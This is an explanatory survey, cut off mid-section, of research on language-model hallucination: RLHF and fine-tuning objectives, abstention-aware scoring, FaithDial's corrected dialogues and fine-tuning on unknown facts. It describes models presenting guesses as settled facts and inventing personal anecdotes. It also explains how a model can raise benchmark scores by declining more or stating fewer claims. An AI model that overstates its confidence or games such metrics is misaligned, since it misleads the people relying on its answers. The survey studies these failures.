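# Fine-tuning on vetted dialogue and penalising hallucinated answers as ways to make language models more faithful

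## What faithfulness means and how a chat model is trained

A chat model is a large language model, a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, which its developer has trained further to answer people. Its output often includes statements that are false or have no basis in a document the user has supplied, and these are as fluent as the rest. Researchers call this hallucination. Developers train against it in two main ways. One is to fine-tune the model on example dialogues that people have checked for invented content. The other is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and is trained to favour those that score higher, with hallucinated answers scoring lower than correct answers or admissions of ignorance. How well either method works depends a good deal on what counts as a hallucination, which researchers have not agreed on.

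### One passage, three faulty answers

Suppose a user pastes in two sentences: "Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the summit of Mount Everest in 1952. They were climbing with a British expedition." The year is wrong, because the ascent was in 1953.

An answer has source faithfulness if the supplied text supports everything it states, and factuality if what it states is true of the world. If the supplied text gives a year as 1952 when the correct year is 1953, the answer "1952" is faithful but not factual, and "1953" is factual but not faithful. Which answer is better depends on what the user needs it for. Someone checking a summary against its source wants 1952, ideally with a note that the date looks wrong, while someone writing a school essay wants 1953.

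Now suppose the user asks for the day of the ascent, which the passage leaves out, and the model answers "29 May" without any hedge. The date is correct, but on five more tries the same model produces 12 April, 2 June, 29 May, 7 May and 30 June. It had no settled answer and presented a guess as a fact. The answer also goes beyond the passage, but its particular fault is a lack of honesty about the model's uncertainty, which a fact-checker with an encyclopedia would miss.

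*Truthful AI* (2021) defines a system as truthful if it states only what is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. The paper points out that a system that states nothing satisfies both definitions. Most measures of hallucination have to account for this.

Honesty is hard to measure because it depends on what a model believes. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's paper on the ChatGPT forerunner InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) measured truthfulness instead, because they could not determine a model's beliefs from its internal workings. Later work infers belief from behaviour. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) compares a model's statement with a belief that the model expresses consistently. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, propose that "I am confident" should mean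 that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. The flat answer "29 May" fails that test. The standard is modest, since a model can be consistently wrong. Yona and her co-authors class such errors as honest mistakes that only more knowledge can fix.

### What counts as a hallucination

The narrow sense of faithfulness comes from tasks with a source text, such as translation and summarisation. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines a hallucination as any part of a summary that the document does not support, even if it is true. Intrinsic hallucinations misrepresent what the document contains, while extrinsic ones add something from outside it. Annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were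 also factually wrong, so the distinction between unfaithful and false hardly mattered in practice for the summarisers of 2020. It matters more for a model that has learned a lot of correct background knowledge. Even in that study, the summarisers that started from pretrained models had the highest share of additions that were true.

Once people began to question chatbots without supplying a document, "hallucination" came to cover false statements about the world as well as claims that a supplied document doesn't support. The two senses can conflict. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that has a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination, but a researcher who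 works on general questions might not. The paper proposes that every test specify its reference (a document, a database or the real world) and which reference takes priority when they conflict.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) separates hallucination from factuality, defining a hallucination as output inconsistent with the prompt or the training data. Under this definition, a model whose training data end in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host is out of date but has not hallucinated. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Declining to answer prevents fabrication but adds no knowledge. However, outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, and *HalluLens* itself uses Wikipedia as a stand-in. The broad definition is easier to apply when judging a training method. It counts as hallucination any content stated as if it were known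 that is false or that the supplied source does not support.

Even the last clause of that definition is disputed. *HalluScore* (2026), a hand-labelled benchmark, counts a wrong answer given with expressed doubt as an error but not as a hallucination. Other benchmarks mark the same answer wrong whether or not it is hedged. A model that learns to put "I think" before its mistakes would therefore improve on *HalluScore* but not on the others.

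### From web text to chat model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts its parameters to give a higher probability to each token that actually comes next. It learns both facts and popular errors this way. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for a human participant, and the largest models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family.

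Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. People write example answers, or check and correct existing ones, and the model trains to reproduce them. For a prompt x and an example answer y made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss that training tries to lower is

SFT loss = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here π is the model, and the expression in brackets is the probability it gives to token t of the example, given the prompt and the tokens before it. This is the pretraining loss applied to hand-picked text. It has no term for truth or for agreement with a source. As Maynez and colleagues observed of summarisers, this kind of training does not necessarily reward faithfulness. If an example dialogue contains an invented detail, the loss falls when the model learns to produce that detail. Any pressure towards faithfulness has to come from the choice of examples, which is why developers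 vet them.

The third stage builds a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Ouyang and colleagues showed contractors between four and nine answers to the same prompt and had them rank the set. Nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs. For each pair, with y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the other, the loss is

reward-model loss = − log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

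where r is the single number that the reward model assigns to an answer and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If both answers get the same score, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by two points, σ gives 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. Only differences count, so the scores have no natural zero, and a score of 3 means nothing except in comparison with other scores.

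In the last stage the SFT model becomes the policy, the model under training by reinforcement learning. It writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The whole procedure, with human judgements behind the reward, goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy maximises

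RLHF objective = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own answers, π₀ is the frozen SFT model, and β is a number that the developer picks. The second term is a penalty for drift. Averaged over answers it equals β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is there because the reward model is only an approximation of what people want, and a policy that wanders far from its starting point may find odd answers that the approximation overrates. In the main InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some ordinary pretraining, to stop the model from losing skills along the way.

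The drift penalty makes it harder to train a model to admit ignorance. Suppose the SFT model responds to some question with "I don't know" once in a thousand tries, and the policy comes to do so half the time. Each of those responses then incurs a penalty of β × log 500, or about 6.2β, which the reward for declining has to outweigh. Declining is therefore harder to learn for a model whose example dialogues never showed anyone doing it.

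### Where a penalty can enter

Developers can penalise hallucination through the raters, by instructing them to rank an answer with invented content below one without. The pairwise loss then trains the reward model to give answers with invented content lower scores, so nobody has to define hallucination in a formula. But the size of the penalty depends on what the reward model learns from thousands of comparisons in which raters were also weighing tone, length and helpfulness. A fabrication that the raters overlook goes unpenalised, and if they prefer a confident wrong answer to "I don't know", the reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher.

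The alternative is to write the penalty into the reward:

reward = r(x, y) − λ h(x, y)

where h counts the hallucinated claims that some checker finds in the answer and λ sets the price of each. The developer can also drop the preference score and pay by outcome, for instance with a three-way reward that ranks a correct answer above an abstention and an abstention above a wrong answer. Either way the price is explicit and adjustable. The weak point moves to the checker, which is usually another language model, and such automatic checks make mistakes of their own.

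### Counting right, wrong and declined answers

Testing whether these methods work requires questions with known answers and a rule for handling abstention, when a model declines to answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions. Each has a single undisputed answer and is hard enough that at least one OpenAI model had got it wrong. A grader model marks every response correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a wrong answer with a hedge still counts as incorrect. Evaluators in 2026 use the same three grades, for example in *Cortex* (2026).

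Accuracy over all questions is the share that the model answers correctly, while attempted accuracy is the share it gets right among the questions it tries to answer. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. In the 2024 SimpleQA results, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of all questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly. But GPT-4o declined to answer only 1% of the questions and Claude declined 35%, so Claude had the higher attempted accuracy, at 44.5% to 38.0%.

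A model asked 100 questions might get 40 right, get 50 wrong and decline 10. If its developer then trained it to be more cautious, it might get 30 right, get 20 wrong and decline 50, without having learned any new facts. If it instead learned the answers to ten of the questions it had got wrong, and was no more cautious than before, it would get 50 right, get 40 wrong and still decline 10.

| | Right / wrong / declined | Accuracy, all questions | Attempted accuracy | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Wrong answers, share of questions not answered correctly |
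|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40 / 50 / 10 | 40% | 44% | 50% | 83% |
| Declines more | 30 / 20 / 50 | 30% | 60% | 20% | 29% |
| Knows ten more facts | 50 / 40 / 10 | 50% | 56% | 40% | 80% |

The cautious model gives ten fewer correct answers, but its accuracy on attempted questions rises from 44% to 60%. Its hallucination rate falls from 50/100 to 20/100 over all questions, and from 50/60 to 20/70 over questions not answered correctly. Bang and colleagues measure the rate over attempted questions, where it falls only from 56% to 40%. The same change is therefore a relative cut of 60%, 66% or 28%, and a headline about fewer hallucinations is hard to interpret without knowing the denominator. The bottom row shows that learning facts barely changes the rate over questions not answered correctly, because that rate mostly reflects what a model does when it lacks the answer.

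*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a 6,000-question benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, calculates the hallucination rate over only the questions a model did not answer correctly, so its figures look high beside others. Grok 4 answered 39% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 64%, which means it hallucinated on about 39% of all questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, or about 22% of all questions.

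One way to keep a model from scoring well by declining to answer is to use a single score that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −p for a wrong one. A model that has probability q of being right raises its expected score by guessing only if q is greater than p/(1 + p). With p = 0, which is plain accuracy, any chance of being right is enough. With p = 1 the model needs to be more than 50% likely to be right, and with p = 9 more than 90%. Jackson and colleagues set p = 1. On that scale the original model in the table scores −10 and both altered versions score +10, although one gave up ten right answers and the other learned ten. Whether the two are equally good depends on how much a wrong answer harms the person who relies on it. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the benchmark's first results.

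Current models cannot tell their right answers from their wrong ones well enough to decline only the wrong ones, so any training that works only by making a model more cautious can be expected to lose some correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a model with a 25% error rate that was more confident in a random right answer than in a random wrong one 71% of the time, a figure within the range found in published studies. Reducing its errors to 5% meant withholding 52% of its correct answers. When the 71% was raised to 85%, the top of that range, the loss was still about 28%. A study that reports only the fall in errors omits this loss.

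Lin and colleagues faced the same problem in TruthfulQA, which counts "No comment" as truthful, so they also scored whether each answer was informative. The best model they tested gave answers that were both true and informative on 21% of the questions.

Long answers need a different unit of measurement, because a biography may contain thirty claims of which twenty are right. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) breaks an answer into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and computes the share that a chosen source supports. ChatGPT scored 58% on biographies that human annotators checked against Wikipedia. This share is claim precision, and here it measures agreement with Wikipedia, so a true detail that Wikipedia omits can count against the model. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) classes all unverifiable claims as hallucinations,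 whereas Liu and colleagues would mark them unknown.

Claim precision also has a version of the abstention problem. Min and colleagues leave refusals out of the average, and they warn that a model can raise its score by stating fewer facts. An answer with 15 supported claims out of 20 scores 75%, but the same answer cut to its five safest claims may score 100%. Min and colleagues also found more errors towards the end of answers, so stopping early should raise the score. Bang and colleagues therefore add a recall measure, the number of supported claims in an answer relative to a target of 32. On their long-form questions, Claude 3 Haiku had higher precision than Llama 3.1 405B (65% to 57%) but lower recall (59% to 74%).

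## FaithDial: fine-tuning on corrected dialogues

A model fine-tuned on example dialogues learns from whatever their writers made up. In 2022 a group led by Nouha Dziri of the University of Alberta measured how much made-up content a popular dialogue dataset contained, then paid people to correct it. The models in these experiments are tiny and obsolete by 2026 standards, but the work is still a useful test of vetting because researchers can train one model on the original conversations and another on the corrected ones, then compare them.

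### The faults in Wizard of Wikipedia

*Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018) collected 22,311 conversations between pairs of crowd workers. One worker, the apprentice, played a curious learner. The other, the wizard, saw paragraphs from Wikipedia before each turn and picked a sentence on which to base the reply. The plan was for a model to take over the wizard's part later. Wizards were told not to parrot the text and to make it fun and engaging, and they could use none of the sentences if none suited them.

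Many wizards chatted instead of keeping to the sentence they had picked. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) asked two linguists to compare 200 wizard replies with the picked sentence, leaving out turns where the wizard had picked none. The linguists found unsupported content in 62% of the replies: 19.7% had no supported content, and 42.3% mixed supported and unsupported content. Crowd workers who labelled 4,000 replies found unsupported content in 74.4%. Two similar datasets were no better, at 66.5% for CMU-DoG (conversations about films) and 63.9% for TopicalChat (conversations about facts from Wikipedia, Reddit and the news).

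These figures count unsupported opinions as well as unsupported facts. About half of the hallucinated content in Wizard of Wikipedia consisted of personal feelings, tastes and experiences. A crowd worker who writes that they love surfing may well be telling the truth, but the same statement is fabricated when it comes from a model that learned to produce it.

Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on the dataset and gave the linguists 200 replies from each to assess. GPT-2, a general language model from 2019, hallucinated in 81.2% of its replies, compared with 62% for the human ones. Two thirds of its replies had no supported content at all, more than three times the human share. In a conversation about cinematography, it generated the claim that it had been practising photography for over 15 years. DoHA, a model that processes the passage and the conversation separately, hallucinated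 in 68.5% of its replies. CTRL, a version of GPT-2 with control tokens that steer it towards the passage, hallucinated in 36.0%, but another 42.0% of its replies were faithful but unhelpful, mostly because they copied the passage and had little to do with what the apprentice had asked.

It isn't clear why GPT-2 hallucinated more than the people it learned from. Dziri and her co-authors suggest several causes, including random sampling during generation and early mistakes that lead to further ones, but they did not test any of them.

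### How workers corrected the dialogues

For the corrected dataset, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022), in *FAITHDIAL*, chose to edit existing conversations because that was faster than writing new ones, and because deleting the bad turns would have left gaps. They took 5,649 conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia and hired ten crowd workers. A worker first judged whether the passage supported the wizard's reply, and then edited it by these rules:

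- Replace unsupported content with content from the passage, in a paraphrase and not a copy.
- If the passage does not answer the question, admit ignorance and carry on with something that the passage does contain.
- Add content from the passage to empty replies such as "That's nice".
- Rewrite a faithful reply that ignores what the other person wanted.

In one conversation the apprentice, who is afraid of sharks, asks whether the wizard surfs. The passage only defines surfing, but the original wizard answered "I absolutely love to surf". In the corrected version the wizard says it is "just your virtual bot" and cannot surf, sympathises about the sharks, and explains what a surfer does. The apprentice had next asked where the wizard liked to surf, which no longer made sense, so the worker changed it to a question about waves outside the ocean. The passage doesn't support the claim to be a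 bot either, but the rules allow it because FaithDial defines the wizard as a bot.

Workers had to pass a 20-question test before they could start. A linguistics student reviewed about ten tasks per worker each day and rejected poor work, and software checked for copying from the passage. The workers edited 84.7% of the wizard's replies (21,447) and 28.1% of the apprentice's turns. Three new workers judged 500 of the corrected replies by majority vote and found 94.4% faithful, compared with 20.9% of replies in the original dataset.

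The edits also gave the dataset many examples of the wizard admitting that it does not know something. A linguist examined a sample of 45 conversations and found that 48% contained something that could not be answered from the passage. In those conversations, the wizard admitted ignorance in about a third of its replies on average. Half of these admissions followed factual questions about the topic, and the rest followed personal questions or requests for an opinion.

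### Hallucination before and after

Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, DoHA, DialoGPT (a dialogue version of GPT-2) and several variants of T5, a Google model that generates output text from input text. They trained each model on either the original or the corrected dialogues, then used it to generate answers to prompts from FaithDial's test set.

FaithDial scores the replies with a critic, a classifier that labels a reply faithful or hallucinated given the passage. The critic was trained on 14,000 hallucinated replies from the original dataset and 20,000 faithful ones, most of them corrected replies. It classified 86.5% of its own test examples correctly. According to the critic, the corrected data cut the share of hallucinated replies from 60.1% to 5.8% for GPT-2, from 59.4% to 5.6% for DialoGPT, and from 53.2% to 4.9% for DoHA. Human raters judged 200 replies from each T5 variant and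 also found a large improvement, though much smaller than those the critic measured.

| Share of replies with hallucination | Critic: original data | Critic: corrected data | Humans: original data | Humans: corrected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 46.5% | 4.3% | 55.8% | 23.2% |
| T5 with control tokens | 45.2% | 5.7% | 44.2% | 20.8% |
| T5 with loss truncation | 41.4% | 4.0% | 42.5% | 24.2% |
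| T5 with contrastive loss | – | 1.4% | – | 19.9% |

Fine-tuning on FaithDial reduced plain T5's hallucination by 91% by the critic's scores, but by 58% by the human raters' judgements. The critic's training may explain some of the gap. All of its hallucinated examples were original replies and most of its faithful ones were corrected replies, so it may have learned to recognise the corrections by their style as well as their accuracy. If T5 picked up the same style, the critic would rate it as more faithful than it is. A second automatic measure, Q², generates questions from a reply and checks whether the passage gives the same answers. Plain T5's Q² score rose only from 75.2 to 79.5, although Dziri and her co-authors suspect that Q² overlooks replies that are partly hallucinated.

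Human evaluation also found hallucinations more often in the models' replies than in the corrected replies they were trained on. About 5.6% of the corrected replies contained hallucinations, and T5 hallucinated about four times as often after training on them. Training on corrected replies removed much of the problem, but a fifth or more of the models' replies still went beyond the passage.

Two of the variants in the table change the training method as well as the data. Loss truncation drops examples on which the model's loss is unusually high, on the theory that these are the noisy ones. With the original data it lowered human-judged hallucination from 55.8% to 42.5%, which is far less than correcting the data achieved. The contrastive loss makes direct use of having good and bad replies to the same prompt:

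contrastive loss = − log [ exp(c · x⁺) / Σ exp(c · x′) ]

Here c is a vector that represents the conversation and passage, x⁺ represents the faithful reply, and the sum runs over that reply and up to eight hallucinated ones. If c matches all nine replies equally well, the fraction is 1/9 and the loss is 2.2. The loss approaches zero as c matches the faithful reply much better than the others. Some of the hallucinated replies came from the original dataset. For the rest, the researchers swapped names or verbs in the passage and had a model write a reply to the altered text. This variant hallucinated the least, but in the human ratings it led plain T5 by only about three points.

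Human raters found plain T5's faithful replies more engaging when it was trained on the corrected data instead of the original data. On a scale from 1 to 4, engagingness rose from 1.72 to 2.33, cooperativeness from 2.97 to 3.63, and abstractiveness from 1.95 to 2.43. Abstractiveness is how far a reply rephrases the passage instead of copying it. The raters scored these qualities only for replies they had already judged faithful, so the comparison leaves out the invented anecdotes, which might have been more entertaining than anything in the passage.

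Models trained on the corrected data also handled questions that the passage could not answer better. On 200 such questions, raters judged 83.2% of replies appropriate for a T5 trained on the corrected data with contrastive loss, compared with 33.3% for a T5 trained on the original data with loss truncation. The two models differ in both data and training method, so the gap overstates the effect of the data alone.

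### Transfer to other conversations

Dziri and colleagues also tested the FaithDial-trained T5 on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat without training it on either dataset (zero-shot transfer). For comparison, they trained a T5 on each dataset's own dialogues.

| Test set | Training data | Hallucination, critic | Hallucination, humans | Cooperativeness | Engagingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopicalChat | TopicalChat | 95.0% | 71.4% | 3.53 | 2.56 |
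| TopicalChat | FaithDial | 59.3% | 41.0% | 3.07 | 2.20 |
| CMU-DoG | CMU-DoG | 95.5% | 68.4% | 3.43 | 1.57 |
| CMU-DoG | FaithDial | 21.8% | 48.4% | 3.29 | 2.14 |

Training on clean data from another domain made the model more faithful than training on noisy data from the target domain, by 30 points on TopicalChat and 20 on CMU-DoG. But the model trained on clean data still hallucinated in 41% of its replies on TopicalChat and 48% on CMU-DoG, about twice its rate on FaithDial. It also became less cooperative on both datasets and less engaging on TopicalChat. For CMU-DoG, the paper's text reports a fall in engagingness, but its table shows a rise. The critic is unreliable on these datasets, since it detected more hallucination than people did on TopicalChat and less than half as much on CMU-DoG.

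Wan, Wu and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in *Sequence-Level Certainty Reduces Hallucination in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*. They fine-tuned four models on FaithDial and scored them with the same critic. The critic classified between 66% and 99% of replies as faithful on FaithDial's test set, but only 32% to 66% on CMU-DoG and 12% to 27% on TopicalChat. Much of the spread came from how the models chose their words. The smallest GPT-2 scored 66.0% with beam search, which looks for the most probable reply overall, and 91.2% with nucleus sampling, which draws each token at random from the likeliest candidates. T5 scored higher with beam search, so neither method was better for every model.

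*Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)* (Lu, Brahman and colleagues, 2023) used reinforcement learning to train a small model that adjusts a fixed chatbot's token probabilities. The reward included the critic's faithfulness score. On FaithDial's test set, the adapted chatbot scored 76.6 out of 100 by that critic, against 58.6 for the best supervised baseline. But those baselines were trained on the uncorrected dialogues, and the plain T5 trained on the corrected ones had already scored 95.7 by the same critic.

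### Dial BeInfo: training with irrelevant passages

FaithDial supplies the right passage for each turn, but a deployed assistant has to search for its passages and often retrieves irrelevant ones. Razumovskaia, Vulić and colleagues at PolyAI, a London company that builds dialogue systems, addressed this problem in *Dial BEINFO for Faithfulness* (2023).

They ruled out Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat because of the audit, and compared three other datasets, looking for answers that matched the passage in meaning without copying it. FaithDial's answers were the closest in meaning (67.3 on a standard automatic score), and only 46% of their words came from the passage. TopiOCQA, a set of question-and-answer conversations about Wikipedia, came next, with a score of 62.9 and 81% of words from the passage. The answers in DoQA, which covers cooking, travel and films, were close to verbatim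 (98% of words), so the team kept DoQA for testing.

The team then made the training prompts harder. They placed four random passages beside the correct one, so the model had to find the relevant text. They also added dialogues, equal to 10% of the original data, in which all five passages were random and the target answer was always "Could you please clarify or rephrase the query?" The model can lower its loss on both kinds of prompt only by checking whether any passage is relevant to the question. Random passages are fairly easy to reject, and the team did not try ones that resemble the correct passage. The fixed reply is also a little misleading, because the user's question may be perfectly clear and the answer simply missing from the passages.

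On DoQA, which the models had not seen in training, the largest model's answers (Flan-T5, with 3 billion parameters) became more similar in meaning to the passages, with the score rising from 67.2 to 80.2. The share of the answers' words that came from the passage rose from 94% to 100%, while overlap with the human reference answers fell slightly. A model that pasted in the passage would get perfect scores on both faithfulness measures, so these gains are weak evidence that the model had learned to answer faithfully in its own words.

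In a more informative test, on 200 real conversations with hotel customers, general training on vetted dialogue helped somewhat and adding hotel examples helped much more. Razumovskaia and colleagues had GPT-4 grade each answer from 0 (information from outside the supplied facts) to 6 (exactly the information requested), with 4 for a request for clarification. The unmodified Flan-T5 averaged 3.55. After training on FaithDial and TopiOCQA it averaged 3.98, but it also copied more, and its answers tended to be either perfect or unsupported. Further training on 2,000 hotel examples raised the average to 4.81, above the 4.63 that GPT-4 gave its own answers. GPT-4 is a poor judge of that comparison because it also wrote the answers in the hotel examples. Two human annotators confirmed that the extra training helped, raising the average from 3.64 to 4.95, but they did not rate GPT-4's answers.

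### Grounded dialogue in 2025 and 2026

Annotators still edit responses by hand in *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025). They correct a model's draft so that the retrieved passages support it, and they can label each turn answerable or unanswerable. FaithDial's workers, by contrast, corrected responses written by other people.

Several newer methods treat fine-tuning on good examples as a first stage. *SCOPE* (2025) found that ordinary fine-tuned models still contradict or go beyond their sources. Adding a second stage of training on preferences between outputs made their summaries and descriptions of data more faithful. *RAC* (2026) applies a similar two-stage method to the questions a search assistant asks when a request is ambiguous.

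By contrast, Pandya (2026), in *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue*, found little benefit from a second training stage. He fine-tuned six models of up to 7 billion parameters on dialogues whose answers cite numbered passages. An automatic check then found hallucination in 0.0% of answers from the three Flan-T5 models. Reinforcement learning with a heavy penalty for citing nonexistent passages added little, which is unsurprising if the measured rate was already zero. Pandya calls for human evaluation, and the FaithDial results are a good reason to wait for it, because human raters found hallucination in about 20% of one model's replies when the critic had found it in only 1.4%. Pandya also warns that a model can attach the right citation to a claim without having used the passage.

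FaithDial is still used as a test set. *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026) replaces the old critic with a version of Claude as the judge and uses a looser rule that also accepts facts from earlier in the conversation. The broader task is not solved. In *MTRAG-UN* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations about documents, models scored well below the reference answers even when they had the right passages.

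### Questions without a source text

All the FaithDial and BeInfo tests supplied passages, so they measured faithfulness to a source, not factuality. There are reasons to doubt that the training would help without a passage. FaithDial's wizard admits ignorance when the passage lacks the answer, which a model can learn to detect by reading. With no passage to check, the model would have to judge what it knows, and the dialogues don't teach that.

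Training on passages may weaken what a model knows. In *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on answers with a relevant text placed before each one, and computed the loss only on the answer. Average accuracy on 11 question sets that supply a text was 5.5 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. But the models came to rely less on their own knowledge and gradually forgot some of it, so the researchers suggest switching to an ordinary fine-tuned model when no text is available. However, fine-tuning on examples without a source can train that model to state facts it never learned.

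## Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

A training answer can be true and still do harm when the question comes with no source text. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a talk in April 2023, and the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg explained it in an essay the same month.

Schulman described a pretrained model as holding a kind of graph of facts from its training text, according to a summary of the talk by the news site The Decoder. Fine-tuning teaches the model to read answers off that graph. Suppose one training example asks for the genre of Star Wars and gives the answer "Sci-Fi". The model already has that fact, so it only learns to state it when asked. If another example asks for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, and the answer, *Solo*, was missing from the pretraining text, the loss still falls as the model gives *Solo* a higher probability. In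 Schulman's view, this teaches the model to answer whether or not it has any basis for the answer.

Checking the examples for errors doesn't catch facts the model doesn't know, because the answers are correct. The people who write and check the examples can't see whether the particular model being fine-tuned knows those facts. Using a stronger model to write the examples has the same drawback. Schulman predicted that small models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, because those answers contain facts that the small models lack.

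Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, argued that training a model on an answer it does not know can have two results. The model may just memorise that one pair, which is harmless but not much use, or it may generalise from the example and learn to make things up. He concluded that questions a model must answer from memory require reinforcement learning, because invented answers score badly over time. He limited the argument to these questions, so it does not cover creative writing, or summaries and questions about a supplied text, where the prompt contains the information needed.

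A commenter on the essay, KastanDay, objected that Schulman's account assumes fine-tuning does not change the facts a model has stored. If training adjusts all of the model's weights, it may add the missing fact, as pretraining does, and nobody thinks pretraining teaches a model to lie. Several groups have since tested whether models learn new facts this way and how this affects their other answers.

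### New facts at the expense of old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, began by estimating what a model knew. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short factual questions such as "Where is Benedict located?" They put each question to the model with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set they took one greedy answer, which uses the most probable token at every step, and 16 random samples. That made 170 answers per question, which they used to sort the facts:

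- HighlyKnown (24% of facts): the greedy answer was right all ten times.
- MaybeKnown (23%): the greedy answer was right some of the time.
- WeaklyKnown (17%): the greedy answer was never right, but at least one random sample was.
- Unknown (36%): all 170 answers were wrong.

The sorting seems sound, because none of the models later fine-tuned on a single category answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly.

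Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts, for up to 50 passes through the data (epochs). The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on separate questions peaked after five to ten epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the Unknown ones. When training stopped at that point, removing the Unknown examples from the data made almost no difference to accuracy.

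The damage came with longer training. With half the data Unknown, accuracy on test questions was 43.0% at the peak and 38.8% after 50 epochs, by which time the model had memorised every example. The model always gave an answer, so each lost correct answer became a false one. A simple linear formula fitted the results well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

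If half of the examples are Unknown, learning all of them lowers accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points, which matches the drop from 43.0% to 38.8%. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were not in the training data, though by less. A model trained only on Unknown facts got 95.6% of HighlyKnown questions right at its peak and 55.8% after 50 epochs.

This suggests that stopping training early or filtering out the Unknown examples would be easy precautions. But filtering can go too far. Training on MaybeKnown facts gave 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for HighlyKnown facts, apparently because the model needs practice at retrieving facts it recalls less reliably. Early stopping is not fully dependable either. Gekhman and colleagues warn that different tasks in one training mix may peak at different times. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (Ye,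 Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that five Llama models trained for a single epoch reached peak accuracy with just 240 examples. With 1,920 examples, Llama 3 8B scored 45.5% after training on facts it never got right beforehand, and 57.5% after training on facts it had got right between a quarter and half of the time.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, best test the objection about training all the weights. They trained every weight of a small Qwen 2.5 model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The model learned about 95% of the unknown facts, so the commenter was right that fine-tuning can add knowledge. But its accuracy on known facts outside the training data fell from a peak of 93% to 78%. When they left out the unknown facts, this accuracy ended at 96%.

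Kaplan and colleagues doubt that a learned habit of baseless answering explains this loss. They invented places, assigned each to a real country, and taught the model these facts. Some places had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. Both kinds were new to the model, so training on either should have formed a habit of baseless answering. But training on a million facts with city-like names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points, while training on facts with codes lowered it by no more than 4 points at any scale. They attribute the loss to new facts interfering with stored facts about similar things.

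If so, developers can limit the damage without changing the data. Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. The model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and it still got 93% of the facts it already knew right. They also tried self-distillation, which penalises the model for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself. With this penalty, the model learned nearly as many new facts as before and lost only about 2 points on the old ones.

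These results do not refute Schulman, though. Kaplan and colleagues tested only questions that the model could already answer, while his argument is mainly about what a model does when it has no answer.

### What a model does when it has no answer

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested that directly. A model cannot easily connect an unfamiliar question with its answer, but it can still lower its loss by learning which answers tend to go with unfamiliar questions. They call the result an intelligent "blind guess":

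blind guess = the distribution P that minimises Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the target answer or reward for example i, and L is the loss. P is a single distribution over answers that does not depend on the question. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would default to P whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

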